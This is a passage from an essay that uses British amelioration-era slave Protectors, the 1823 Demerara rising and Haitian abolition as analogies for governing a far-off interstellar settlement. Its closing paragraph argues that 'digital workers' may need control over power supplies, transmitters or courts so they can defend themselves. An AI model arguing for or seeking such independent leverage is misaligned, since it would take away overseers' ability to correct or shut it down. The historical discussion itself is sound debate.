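These records are not enough to calculate how much abuse the Protectors prevented. A low success rate might mean that officials were biased, that some complaints were weak, or that fear of the Protector had already stopped the worst offences. But the threat of punishment was probably small. If enslaved people reported one offence in 50, and Protectors upheld 15% of the complaints, a manager would pay £10 for about one offence in 330, an average of roughly sevenpence per offence.

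McMillan concludes that the office did little more than provide written evidence of continued violence and ill health. Some historians judge amelioration less harshly, because food and medical care had improved on many estates since the 1780s. But owners had their own reasons to make these improvements, since after 1807 they could no longer replace the dead with new captives from Africa.

### How far the comparison reaches

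The record of these organisations favours survivors, as does that of old spacecraft. The Hudson's Bay Company lasted for more than 350 years and kept its papers, so economists can study it, while a company whose agents ruined it in its first decade would have left far fewer records.

Communication delay made distant empires harder to rule, but it seldom ended them by itself. Spain ruled Peru for nearly three centuries with letters that took months to arrive, and Britain lost most of its empire after the telegraph and the aeroplane had made it easier to govern. Both cases count against the claim that "Distance, not ideology, ends empires," which appears in a Space Review essay that cites chartered companies as precedents for governing in space.

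The delays were also tiny by interstellar standards, and the home country had other means of control. It could send a fleet within a year, stop buying a colony's sugar or recall a governor, and its agents usually hoped to retire there. A method that worked under those conditions might fail near Proxima, so the good results of the navy and the companies are only modestly encouraging.

The Protectors failed even though they lived in the colony and could summon a manager within days, so distance doesn't explain their failure. The home government could write to them, get an answer in a few months, and dismiss them if it disliked the answer, but it still couldn't make them protect people reliably. Moving the overseer to the settlement removes the delay but doesn't determine whose side he takes.

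### Whether local protectors need a distant power

The Protectors existed only because the British government imposed the office, which it could do in Trinidad and Berbice because they had no elected assembly. Planter-controlled assemblies in Jamaica and other colonies resisted the reforms for years or passed weaker versions.

Local rulers could even delay news from home. In July 1823 the government of Demerara received London's first instructions on improving the treatment of enslaved people and delayed making them public. Rumours spread among enslaved people that the king had freed them and that their owners were hiding it. In August more than 10,000 of them revolted, and soldiers crushed the rising, killing perhaps 200. The following year the governor reported that many enslaved people in the colony were remarkably well informed about what was said of them in Parliament and the newspapers.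 To prevent such secrecy, home could address its messages to every mind in a settlement, so that no official could withhold them.

Britain's backing mattered most at the end. The reforms had encouraged enslaved people to report abuses to magistrates, and *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct* connects these complaints with the Act of 1833, which provided for the gradual emancipation of 800,000 people. On that view, the complaints achieved more by influencing Parliament than through the Protectors who dismissed them. But Parliament could act because it had soldiers, warships and control over the colonies' main market, and because it paid the owners £20 million. A government on Earth could send Proxima the text of such an Act, but could not back it with force, trade or money.

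People's own power to resist may also protect them, as it did in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, which was France's richest colony. Enslaved people there rebelled in 1791. Two years later Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, a commissioner from Paris who needed their help against foreign armies and hostile planters, declared slavery abolished in the north of the colony without waiting for permission. Paris confirmed the decision in 1794 and extended it to the other colonies. In 1802 Napoleon set out to reverse abolition. He restored slavery in Guadeloupe, but in Saint-Domingue the people he meant to enslave had an army and defeated his forces, with terrible loss of life.

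Their freedom survived the loss of home's support because they could defend it themselves. A digital worker running on its exploiter's computer starts out unable to do that. If home wants its protection to outlast its influence, it may have to give such minds some control over the power supply, the transmitter or the courts while it still can.
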